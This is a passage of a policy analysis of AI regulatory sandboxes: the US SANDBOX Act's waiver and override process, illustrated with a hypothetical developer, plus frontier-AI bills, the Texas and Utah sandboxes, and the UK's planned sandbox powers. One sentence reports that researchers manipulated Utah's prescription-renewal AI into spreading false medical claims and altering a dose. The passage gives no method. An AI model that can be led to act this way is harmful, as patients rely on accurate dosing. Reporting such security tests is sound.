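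The applicant must also name each rule it wants waived, explain why, and say for how long. It must describe a benefit, but greater efficiency in its own business is enough, even if the public doesn't benefit. It must then explain why the benefits outweigh the reasonably foreseeable risks and how it will reasonably mitigate those risks.

OSTP has 14 days to forward the application to each agency whose rules it would affect. The agency consults technical experts and the private sector, and must decide within 90 days, though it can request one 30-day extension. An agency that refuses must estimate how likely the harm is and explain why it could not approve part of the application. The bill requires no such estimate from an agency that approves. If the agency would accept a safer version, the company gets 60 days to revise its plan and the agency gets up to 60 more to review it.

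If the agency misses its deadline, OSTP's director must presume the agency does not object and may proceed with the application. If the agency refuses, the company can appeal to the director, who decides within 60 days whether the appeal "sufficiently addresses" the agency's concerns. The director can then approve the waiver over the agency's refusal.

The director could also apply for a waiver without a request from a company. If an agency refused, the director would prepare a statement in reply and then rule on it, which Kraus describes as deciding one's own appeal. Once the director obtained the waiver, any person could apply to use it, so an exception that began as a test could become available to a whole industry.

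Suppose Congress had passed the bill and the programme had opened on 1 November 2027. Tamarack applies for a waiver of the lending regulation, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes that regulation, rejects the application.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 January 2028 | Tamarack files a complete application |
| 17 January 2028 | Last day for OSTP to forward it; the bureau receives it |
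| 16 April 2028 | The 90-day review ends, but the bureau has obtained an extension |
| 16 May 2028 | The bureau refuses on its last permitted day |
| 1 June 2028 | Tamarack appeals to OSTP's director (the bill sets no deadline for this) |
| 31 July 2028 | The director approves on the last permitted day |
| 14 September 2028 | Last day for OSTP to supply a written agreement; all sides sign and the waiver begins |
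| 24 October 2028 | Tamarack's first report is due |
| Early May 2029 | OSTP may recommend that Congress repeal the regulation |
| 14 October 2029 | Tamarack's midterm report is due |
| 15 August 2030 | Tamarack's end-of-term report is due, with notice that it wants a renewal |
| 14 September 2030 | The first two-year term ends |
| 14 September 2038 | The fourth and last renewal ends |
| 1 November 2039 | The programme itself ends, 12 years after it opened |

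Had the bureau neither answered nor sought an extension, the director could have moved ahead on 17 April 2028, fifteen weeks after Tamarack applied.

### The risks a company must mitigate

The bill names three kinds of harm. A "health and safety risk" is one likely to cause bodily harm, death or a substantial adverse effect on someone's health. A "risk of economic damage" is one likely to cause tangible, physical harm to a consumer's property or assets. The third is unfair or deceptive trade practices, as federal consumer law defines them.

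These definitions suit faulty products better than catastrophes. Suppose Tamarack estimates from its tests that there is a one in 500 chance its model will help somebody kill 5,000 people in the coming year. That is ten expected deaths, but few people would call the attack "likely". A cyberattack that wrecked a power company's equipment would not directly damage a consumer's property. And a thief who copied model weights would cause no physical harm until somebody used them.

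An agency could still raise dangers beyond the three risks the bill names. The applicant must describe all reasonably foreseeable risks, "including" those three, and the agency's written decision may list others. But the provision requiring the agency to weigh benefits against risks mentions only the three.

The waiver takes effect when the company signs an agreement with OSTP's director and the head of the agency. The agreement must contain terms to mitigate every risk listed in the agency's decision. It must also require the company to report, within 72 hours, any incident that harms a consumer's health or safety, causes economic damage or involves an unfair practice. A company serving consumers must tell them publicly about the test and its risks.

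If an agency issued no decision, approval would be faster but these safeguards would be weaker. The agency would have listed no risks, so the bill would require no particular mitigation terms, though the director could still insist on some. The agency head must still sign and could object then, but the bill does not specify what happens if the agency head refuses.

Once a waiver is in effect, the director can revoke it only if the company breaks the agreement, and must first give the company at least 30 days to fix the breach. If the company complies with the agreement and people are still hurt, the bill provides no way to stop the test early unless the agreement includes one. A European sandbox authority could suspend the test in that case.

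### Renewal and permanent repeal

A company can renew its waiver up to four times, for a total of ten years. The director must grant each renewal unless circumstances have materially changed or the company has broken its agreement and failed to correct the problem. The agency whose rule is waived has no vote on renewals.

OSTP must report to Congress every year on who received waivers, how many consumers the waivers affected, and what benefits and harms followed. Each May, it must also send a "special message" recommending rules to amend or repeal because companies have operated safely without them. Congress could act on the message under a fast procedure that limits House debate to two hours and bars filibusters in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome one. A simple majority in each chamber and the president's signature would then change the rule for everyone.

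The message would lean towards repeal because it has to explain why each rule that OSTP had waived, or that agencies had refused to waive, should be amended or repealed. The timing is also poor. In the example above, OSTP could recommend repeal in May 2029, when Tamarack had been lending for less than eight months and had filed one report, written 40 days after it began.

### Frontier duties the bill could reach today

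OSTP could waive almost none of the current frontier safety duties. The detailed American ones are in the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which OSTP could not waive. Companies have accepted some commitments at federal level, but Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord their chief executives signed with President Trump in September is voluntary. Companies would therefore not need a waiver to ignore it.

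The closest federal equivalent is export control. Anthropic had to halt access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of export restrictions, which the government lifted on 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The Commerce Department's export regulations are agency rules, and the SANDBOX Act makes no exception for national security, so OSTP could in principle waive one over Commerce's objection. It could not lift an order addressed to a single company, because the Act's definition of "rule" excludes rules for particular named parties.

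A federal waiver might also affect a state duty indirectly. If California accepted compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, and OSTP then waived the federal rule for Tamarack, the company might argue that it met California's requirement because the waived rule no longer required anything of it. A court would more probably hold that a company excused from the federal rule has to meet the state one.

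For now, the rules that companies want to escape are mostly product rules. Besides the lending rule and the banking guidance, Kraus mentions transport regulations that assume a human operator. Relief from planning and energy rules is less obvious but possible, because the bill covers any "artificial intelligence development method", meaning any business model or production method that uses AI even in part. For example, a data centre that used AI to manage its generators might claim to qualify for relief from a federal pollution rule.

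### If Congress wrote a frontier law

The SANDBOX Act would matter much more if Congress created federal duties for frontier AI and let an agency write the detailed rules. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, would do this. It grew out of the discussion draft they circulated in June.

Some of the duties in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) are set by the statute itself, so a sandbox waiver could not lift them. The bill would turn the states' framework duty and Illinois's annual audit into federal requirements for large frontier developers. The largest developers would also have to retain a licensed outside body to assess whether their safeguards are adequate. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

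The strictness of these duties would depend on the Commerce Department. A new under secretary would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for the frameworks, and would also set minimum requirements for the outside assessments and rules on the assessors' conflicts of interest. These would all be agency rules, and the SANDBOX Act expressly covers such rules even when Congress has ordered the agency to make them.

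Suppose Commerce required every framework to have outside specialists try to steal the company's model weights twice a year. Tamarack could ask for a waiver, arguing that the exercise slowed its research. If Commerce refused, OSTP's director could overrule it. With a waiver, Tamarack would still need a framework describing how it secured its weights, because the statute requires one. But the framework could describe a weaker practice, and the auditor, who checks whether Tamarack follows its framework, would find that it had complied.

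The FRONTIER Act also lets the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A sandbox waiver could not lift such an order, because the order would apply to one developer and rest directly on the statute.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own substantive duties on frontier risk, so a company with a federal waiver could escape such duties at both the federal and state level. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would preserve more protective state laws, Broadband Breakfast reports. Under that version, California could still hold Tamarack to any duty stricter than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month, according to Lau and colleagues.

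SANDBOX Act waivers would affect the other proposals pending in December 2026 to different degrees. In September, senators were debating a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). OSTP could not waive a duty of care written into a statute, but it could waive an agency rule that spelled out the reasonable steps. Anthropic's draft bill would let a federal judge order a model suspended, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, and OSTP has no power over a judge's order.

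Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists a more drastic bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. The SANDBOX Act could not waive the ban itself, but it could waive the new agency's rules unless Congress excluded them.

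None of these bills was close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. By early December, Democrats were preparing to take up AI safety in the new Congress. Besides proposing the SANDBOX Act, Cruz has helped draft a Senate bill on catastrophic AI risks, according to The News International. In November he told reporters that he hoped the parties would find common ground on the subject, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. If Congress passed both his sandbox and a frontier law, one sentence excluding the frontier rules from the definition of "covered provision" would prevent the sandbox from waiving them.

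### Whether old rules justify so wide a power

Supporters argue that agencies wrote many of their rules before modern AI existed. Akin's *Chair Cruz Introduces “Sandbox” Bill/AI Framework* (2025) quotes the aim of testing products "without being held back by outdated or inflexible federal rules". The US Chamber of Commerce and the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology group, back the bill, according to Common Dreams. Supporters have a good case for waiving rules that serve no purpose once software replaces a person. For example, a regulation about how a driver reaches the brake pedal protects nobody in a driverless vehicle, and a trial could help the regulator work out what should replace it.

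Kraus accepts that old rules can fit badly but thinks self-driving cars arguably need new standards rather than none. The bill allows agencies to modify a rule instead of waiving it, but does not encourage them to. It also does not require evidence that would show whether a rule was useless. Companies report their own results, and nobody has to compare them with similar companies that kept following the rule. A rule against a rare accident may look unnecessary for years before the accident happens.

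Cruz also argues that the United States must stay ahead of China. Kraus replies that some rules help it do so, such as a proposed requirement for advanced chips to report their location so that officials can enforce export controls. In testimony to Congress, the consumer group Public Citizen (2025) rejected the premise that the country must choose between regulation and competitiveness.

*The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, published in September 2026 by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the bill an "unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". The bill's definitions are indeed broad. A company qualifies by using AI somewhere in its business, and it can seek waivers of rules that are not about AI. The bill leaves statutes, state laws and consumers' lawsuits in place, so the Center for Progressive Reform's *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* overstates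 the possible exemptions when it calls them "nearly limitless". But agency rules contain most of the working detail of federal safety law, so many safety requirements could still be waived.

Cruz has said that a sandbox is "not a free pass", and he can point to the written agreement, the 72-hour reports and the surviving right to sue. Public Citizen objects that companies with untested products would get "hall passes" from rules designed to protect the public. The right to sue constrains a company whose product injures an identifiable customer. It would constrain a developer less if its frontier model helped someone release a pathogen, because the victims might never have dealt with the developer and the damages could exceed its assets.

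In a letter opposing the bill, the screenwriters' union WGA (2025) argues that the ten-year limit allows far more time than anyone could need to pilot a product. A supporter might reply that investors will not fund a new kind of vehicle or medical device if permission could end after two years. That would justify a long waiver for some products, but not near-automatic renewal for all of them.

### Silence and override

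Default approval addresses a real incentive to delay. Officials who approve a harmful product face public blame, but hardly anyone notices when they delay a useful one. If missing a deadline has no consequence, an agency can block an application by never acting on it.

But an agency may also miss the deadline because it has too few specialists, and the bill neither caps the number of applications nor funds their review. The most technical applications are then the most likely to be approved without review. The bill could have treated a missed deadline as a refusal and let the company appeal immediately. This would have protected applicants from delay while ensuring that someone examined the risks before the waiver began.

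The override has a similar rationale, since an agency may be too attached to a rule it wrote and an outside review could correct for that. The president already directs most agencies, so a White House office can often get the decision it wants from them without a new law. Under the override, the director would at least have to publish some explanation, in a filed statement on how the company had met the agency's concerns.

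Yet the director is poorly placed to give a neutral second opinion. The bill's stated purposes are all economic or technological, and the director would be judging appeals in a programme that OSTP had been told to make attractive. The power would extend to commissions that Congress insulated from the president, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Courts might not provide much of a check either. The bill lists the decisions people can challenge in court, and the director's approval on appeal is not clearly among them, although a challenger could rely on general administrative law.

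The gap in knowledge between an agency's staff and the director could be especially wide for frontier rules. Commerce's staff might have refused Tamarack's waiver after reading confidential assessments of what its model could do and how easily somebody could steal it. The director could overrule them based on Tamarack's written appeal, without commissioning any tests.

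## Relief from state frontier laws: state sandboxes and federal preemption

The SANDBOX Act would not change state laws, which contain all the detailed American duties on frontier developers. Only Congress or the state that passed such a law can set it aside. The frontier acts of California, New York and Illinois contain no sandbox exception, since none lets an agency exempt a particular developer.

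Texas and Utah run AI sandboxes that can suspend legal requirements, but neither state has a frontier law to suspend. Their programmes are useful mainly as a guide to what a state with such a law could waive.

### What Texas can waive

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, created a sandbox run by the state's Department of Information Resources. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2025) allows a participant to test an AI system for up to 36 months without the licence or registration it would normally need. The department can extend a test for "good cause", and the statute does not limit the extension.

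Applicants must describe the system, assess how it may affect consumers, privacy and public safety, and explain how they will deal with any harm. They must also prove that they comply with federal AI law. The department and each agency that would normally license or regulate the activity must approve the test. A Texas regulator can therefore block a test in its own field, whereas under the SANDBOX Act the White House could overrule a federal regulator.

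The statute allows the state to waive "certain laws and regulations related to the testing" but does not list them. Once the state has waived a rule, the attorney general may not bring charges for breaking it, and state agencies may not impose fines or take away licences. This protection covers any violation during the testing period, so the state cannot punish the company for it after the test ends. The chapter does not bar private lawsuits.

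The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* keeps one group of rules in force for everybody. It forbids people to develop or deploy AI intended to incite suicide, violence or crime. It also forbids AI made with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or with the sole intent of violating constitutional rights or producing child sexual abuse material. Government bodies may not use AI for social scoring, and they must tell consumers when they are interacting with AI. A company that breaks these rules has 60 days after notice from the attorney general to fix the problem. If it doesn't, it faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and up to $200,000 for an incurable one.

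None of these is a frontier safety duty. The prohibitions on private companies mostly require intent, which a developer lacks when its model helps a stranger make a pathogen. The act also protects a developer from liability when someone else uses its system in a prohibited way.

If Texas later passed a frontier law like California's, the sandbox might be able to waive it. The statute protects only that one group of rules from waiver, so the legislature would have to add the new duties to the group to protect them too. Frontier developers could plausibly apply, because the programme covers "research, training, testing" before release as well as trials with customers. And if the attorney general enforced the new law, as in California, the developer might not need a specialist agency's approval.

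Supervision would also be slow for a dangerous model. Participants report every quarter on performance, risks and user feedback, but the chapter sets no deadline for reporting an accident. Agencies can recommend that the department remove a participant whose system poses an undue risk to the public, but the statute does not require the department to follow that advice.

A Texas waiver also has no effect on other states' laws, so Tamarack would still have its duties under California law even if it trained its next model in Texas as a sandbox participant.

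### Utah's agreement on prescription renewals

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, negotiates a separate "regulatory mitigation agreement" with each company and the agencies that regulate it. According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, the terms can include compensation for users, time to correct a breach, and civil fines. The office's first agreements covered ElizaChat, a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions.

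The best-documented agreement is with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions, which would normally be unlawful in Utah without a licence. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026), signed in October 2025, the state's licensing division promises to "forgo any enforcement action" against the company for these renewals. It makes a similar promise to doctors whose names appear on them.

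Most of this is enforcement relief, but the agreement also changes some telehealth rules. It treats the system as complying with several of them if the system follows state-approved procedures, and it drops the requirement to keep medical records and make them available to each patient.

All other law continues to apply, including privacy and cybersecurity law. Patients can still sue, and state bodies other than the licensing division can still act against the company. The agreement lasts 12 months, and the office can extend it once by up to 12 more. The office can end it at any time for any reason. Under the SANDBOX Act, by contrast, the White House could revoke a waiver only if the company broke its terms.

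Doctronic's system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the medicine. It may not change a treatment plan or prescribe controlled substances. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the system may renew 190 medicines and that Doctronic has taken out malpractice insurance for it. The system asks about side effects, allergies and other drugs, and must pass difficult cases to a physician.

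The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes the pilot's three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. If the results are good enough, physicians then review each renewal soon after the system issues it. In the last phase, they check only a random sample.

After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had analysed the cases where its system and the doctors disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most of the work of measuring them for later phases.

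TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results after five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a physician. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a lab result, before approving the other 9%. So in about one in 15 of all requests, the system would have renewed a prescription without information that a doctor wanted. Doctors also considered 31% of its referrals unnecessary.

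These figures support keeping a doctor in the process during the first phase. They are weaker evidence that the system could work alone, partly because the doctors judged each case from information the system had gathered.

Outside security tests were less reassuring. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that researchers had tricked the technology behind the service into spreading false medical claims and altering a dose. The state acknowledged that a third-party report had found potential vulnerabilities, but concluded that the pilot's guardrails made harm to "typical users" much less likely. That is a fair answer for a refill service, where someone who manipulates the system often risks only their own health, but a poor one for a frontier model, where the main worry is the rare user who wants to hurt many other people.

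Utah's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after the state had made it. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused the next day on the grounds that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. They also pointed out that the board's role is advisory and stressed that the system could not start new prescriptions.

By October, Utah had approved a pilot in which AI issues initial prescriptions for acne treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). It approved two other pilots at the same time, for refills and for pelvic floor therapy. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, had already warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to a tool after the state has accepted it. Utah approved these as separate pilots, so they don't quite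 fit her description. But the ban on new prescriptions was a term of one contract, so it did not limit what the state could agree to next.

Mello also found the contract unclear about how far Doctronic would be liable for errors that injured patients. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, but it does not settle how a court should judge a prescribing decision that no doctor made.

Federal law is another uncertainty. The Food and Drug Administration had taken no position on the pilot when it began, and Zach Boyd, the director of Utah's AI office, told Politico that the state would "just take care of our side". The office can offer agreements in any industry, so in theory it could make one with a frontier developer. But the agreement could limit enforcement only by Utah's own agencies, which have no frontier duties to enforce.

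### OpenAI's proposal to trade cooperation for relief

In a submission to the White House dated 13 March 2025, OpenAI proposed a form of relief that would apply in every state. Christopher Lehane, the company's vice president of global affairs, sent the submission while the White House was preparing its AI Action Plan.

Lehane (2025) described a "tightly-scoped framework for voluntary partnership" between AI companies and the federal government. The Commerce Department would oversee it, perhaps through a redesigned US AI Safety Institute, the federal body that tested advanced models. Participating companies would share what they knew about their models' risks and abilities, and could test models at secure federal sites.

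In return, the government would give them classified intelligence about threats, protect the information they shared and make it easier for them to win federal contracts. They would also receive "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". Lehane's example of such a regulation was SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024. He conceded in a footnote that only Congress could preempt state law.

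Lehane called part of this a "sandbox for American start-ups", but he wanted the relief to help "AI companies of all sizes". The Texas and Utah sandboxes temporarily excuse a company from particular rules while it tests a particular system. OpenAI's relief would instead apply to the company itself, across the whole country, with no stated end date. The company would cooperate with a federal office rather than obey a state safety rule under supervision.

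There is a reasonable case for this exchange. Federal specialists with access to classified information can test whether a model would help build a nuclear or biological weapon, which a state attorney general's office is badly placed to do. A company may also speak more freely about a weakness if it does not expect to be sued over it.

But Lehane specified the relief much more precisely than the cooperation. The proposal set no minimum tests, no level of risk that would stop a release and no deadline for reporting an accident. Suppose Tamarack joined, and federal testers found that its model gave useful help with a pathogen. Tamarack would no longer owe California a safety framework, and the proposal would not oblige it to fix the model. Tamarack could also leave the partnership, though it would presumably then lose its protection from state law.

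Later events weaken the claim that companies need relief before they will cooperate. The government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), CAISI was working voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by June 2026, although Congress had not preempted any state's frontier law. The companies may have cooperated in the hope that Congress would do so.

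OpenAI has since asked for more than a voluntary scheme. In September 2026 it called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported.

### Federal duties in exchange for a bar on state laws

Congress first considered blocking state AI laws without putting other rules in their place. In 2025, Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A second attempt, attached to the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. The order puts pressure on states to change their laws, but each law stays in force until the state changes it.

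Texas had anticipated such pressure. When Governor Abbott signed the state's AI act in June 2025, he told agencies to protect the state's federal funding if federal law later prohibited state enforcement. His statement is printed with the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025).

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026, would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, but it would also place federal duties on large frontier developers. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan came to support a bill after Anthropic announced the cybersecurity capabilities of its Mythos model.

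The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out the federal duties, most of which resemble those of the three states.

| Subject | State laws | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Required in all three states | Required nationwide |
| Incident reports | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 15 days |
| Reports of imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
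| Outside audit | Illinois only, every year from 2028 | Every six months |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation per day |

For Tamarack, this would be a demanding substitute. Auditors licensed by CAISI would check twice a year whether it was following its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Fines could grow far larger than California's. But New York and Illinois would have to wait up to 15 days for news they would otherwise get in three. The draft would also protect auditors from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, which removes one reason for them to be careful, though CAISI could still revoke their licences.

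The draft's substitute duties would also apply only to frontier developers, and mostly to the large ones, while its bar on state laws would cover laws on developing any AI model. Tech Times reports that Trahan's office named California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, among the laws the draft would preempt. In its place, the draft offers only a federal pilot to design a template for documenting models. A company that makes small models would therefore gain relief from state laws without taking on any new duty.

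It is unclear which state laws would survive. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* quotes the draft as barring laws "specifically regulating the development" of models. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI, enforce generally applicable laws and let injured people sue under common law. Trahan's office said the three states' frontier laws would be "federalized". Yet some duties in those laws begin when a company releases a model. A state could argue that these duties concern deployment, and courts would have to decide.

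Accounts also disagree on what would happen after three years. Broadband Breakfast reports that the federal transparency and audit duties would expire together with the bar, while the official summary mentions an expiry date only for the bar. In either case the state laws should become enforceable again, because preemption normally blocks a state law without repealing it. A developer might then face both federal and state duties, or only the state ones if the federal duties had expired.

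### The patchwork argument and the states' reply

Supporters of the draft wanted to spare companies from following many different state laws. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, warned against "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", as quoted in FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Lehane made a similar argument a year earlier, when he counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures.

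That count included proposals on every kind of AI, and most proposals never become law. Only three states have passed frontier laws, and the laws share much of their wording. A developer can comply with all three by meeting the shortest deadline and paying for the Illinois audit. The patchwork argument is stronger as a prediction, because other states could write conflicting definitions or require different tests for the same model.

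State lawmakers objected to the draft in a letter to Congress organised by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal* reports their complaint that the bar would override state laws on any AI model "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". The complaint is too sweeping, because large frontier developers would face a substantial federal framework, but it is accurate for many other subjects, including training data. The lawmakers also feared that technology companies would use the provision in court against laws that Congress had not meant to displace, which is plausible given its wording.

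Others rejected any bar on state action. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO trade union federation, told reporters that it was unacceptable to tie states' hands, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers doubted the draft could pass even in committee.

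In the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan kept the same central exchange, giving developers relief from state laws in return for federal duties. In November, Trahan proposed changes that would make the federal duties a minimum, so developers would still have to follow stricter state laws. The New York and Illinois laws will take effect in January 2027 unless Congress acts first.

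## Powers to suspend legislation for a trial: the United Kingdom and South Korea

The SANDBOX Act would let the White House waive agency rules but not acts of Congress. The British government plans to go further by asking Parliament for a general power to suspend parts of an Act while companies test products on real customers. South Korea has offered this kind of relief since 2019, and one part of its programme limits it to designated zones.

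### Why ministers need Parliament's permission

A British minister cannot suspend an Act of Parliament on the government's authority. James II claimed that power in the 1680s and used it against the laws that penalised Catholics and Protestant dissenters. After his fall, the Bill of Rights of 1689 declared it illegal to suspend laws without Parliament's consent. So if a minister told a company to ignore a statute, a court could still apply it and an injured person could still rely on it.

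Old statutes can therefore block new products even when nobody in government wants them to. Some of the laws on what may use British roads and pavements date from 1835, according to *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a call for evidence from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The Highway Act 1835 makes it an offence to drive a carriage on a footpath, and a small delivery robot may well count as a carriage. Neither a council nor the transport secretary can waive the act, even if they support the robots.

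Parliament can, however, let ministers change an Act through secondary legislation, meaning rules they make under powers an Act gives them. Lawyers call this a Henry VIII power. MPs and peers can normally accept or reject such rules but not amend them, and they rarely reject any.

The Treasury already has a similar power over the systems that settle trades in shares and bonds. In the committee debate reproduced in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 13*, one member asked the minister to define the "limited period" of a test and to explain how Parliament would judge the results. The Bank of England and the FCA now run a sandbox for digital securities under that power. The new power would cover the whole economy, so Parliament would know much less when it passed the Act about which laws ministers would later suspend.

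### From an old law to a licensed trial

The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a guide for businesses, describes a planned process in which someone identifies a law that stands in the way, the government legislates for a sandbox, and companies apply to join only after that. Under the American bill, each company would instead name the rules it wanted to be exempt from.

Suppose a company wants its robots to carry medicines from pharmacies in Coventry to patients' homes. Ministers would make an order suspending the 1835 ban for two years for licensed delivery robots in the city. The company would then apply for a licence. DSIT wants licences to contain safeguards, monitoring and restrictions that suit each product, so this one might cap the robots' speed and require a human operator who could take control remotely. Because the licence would replace the protection that the ban gave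 pedestrians, their safety would depend heavily on a document that Parliament might never see.

Regulators would collect data during the trial and could end it at any time. Any law that the order had not modified would still apply. A pedestrian knocked down by a robot could still sue, because DSIT promised not to affect people's existing routes to compensation. After two years the order would expire and the robots would be unlawful again, unless ministers used a further power to make the change permanent for every company in the country.

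DSIT left open whether a central Lab or a lead regulator would run the trials. A central Lab would give companies a single point of entry and could draw on the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. A lead regulator would know its own sector better.

### The AI Growth Lab and the Regulating for Growth Bill

The plan began as an AI policy. DSIT's call for evidence, which ran from 21 October 2025 to 7 January 2026, proposed an "AI Growth Lab" to supervise trials of AI products in any sector. One of its examples was radiology, where regulations require a registered professional to take legal responsibility for each scan and its interpretation. Software can flag a possible tumour but cannot lawfully handle the scan and its interpretation alone, and a trial could test the effects of letting it do so.

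DSIT credited the FCA's sandbox with bringing products to market 40% faster, and offered this as evidence for sandboxes that modify statutes. But the FCA could waive only its own rules, so the figure is, if anything, evidence of how much a regulator can achieve without power to modify statutes. DSIT also expected participants to attract 6.6 times more investment than they would without a sandbox. Since sandboxes select promising companies, some of that difference would probably exist anyway.

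The call for evidence also promised to explore place-based sandboxes beside the AI Growth Zones, where the government is speeding up data centre construction. DSIT had in mind "embodied AI", such as robots, which need physical space to move in. Traffic law governs what a robot does on a particular road, so ministers could sensibly relax it there, but doing so would not help a company training a model in a nearby data centre. The later guide for businesses describes a UK-wide programme and doesn't mention zones, so the idea may have lapsed.

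Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, asked the government on 26 March 2026 what legislation it planned for the Lab, as recorded in Hansard's *AI Growth Lab* (2026). The government announced a Regulating for Growth Bill in the King's Speech on 13 May. According to the Prime Minister's Office briefing, *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), the bill's sandbox power would extend well beyond AI, to medicines, uncrewed ships and defence technology. The bill would also give regulators such as the Health and Safety Executive a stronger duty to consider growth, which could put some pressure on officials supervising a trial to let it succeed.

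While the bill was in preparation, the government opened a weaker version of the Lab that needed no new law. The UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*, dated 8 June 2026, announces a scheme in which four regulators advise companies that make AI for lawyers and conveyancers. Legal requirements "will remain the same", and taking part does not count as approval. Advice may still be all that many companies need. Responsible AI UK (2026), a research network that answered the call for evidence, argued that companies often think the law is stricter than it is. Some, for example, refuse to share truly anonymous data because they wrongly think data protection law covers it.

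The bill has been slow to appear. On 29 July, the law firm Osborne Clarke still called it "forthcoming" in *Products* (2026). HM Treasury promised in *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026), published on 7 September, that the sandbox powers would be ready to use in 2027, but still described them as "to be delivered" through the bill. Until the government publishes the clauses, only its descriptions indicate how far the power will reach.

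### Whether the "red lines" would protect safety rules

DSIT proposed that the enabling Act specify which laws ministers could modify and which they could never modify. It intended these "red lines" to cover consumer protections, safety provisions, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property.

The promise on safety matters most for frontier developers and is the least settled of these promises. When DSIT asked the public which laws to protect, it did not include safety in its list of examples. The briefing on the King's Speech promised safeguards for consumers, workers and human rights, but did not name safety either. It did give a general assurance that sandboxes would not undermine regulatory protections.

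A red line around every safety provision would also rule out some of DSIT's own examples. The radiology regulations protect patients from unnecessary radiation partly by requiring a trained person to justify each exposure. Ministers could not let software take over that role without modifying a safety provision. They must therefore have in mind a narrower class of safety rules, which they have not defined.

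### A future frontier law

The United Kingdom has not enacted any safety duties for frontier AI, so ministers would currently have none to suspend. Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) notes that the government's programme contained no dedicated AI bill. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, who can leave the arrangement and so do not need an exemption from it.

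If Parliament later passed a frontier AI law, whether ministers could suspend it would depend on how the sandbox power was drafted. British statutes that let ministers amend other Acts often confine the power to Acts passed earlier or in the same session of Parliament. With that limit, ministers could not suspend a frontier AI law passed in 2029. A closed list of modifiable laws would have the same effect until the frontier AI law was added to it. If the power instead covered all legislation outside the red lines, whether ministers could suspend the law would depend on what "safety provisions" meant.

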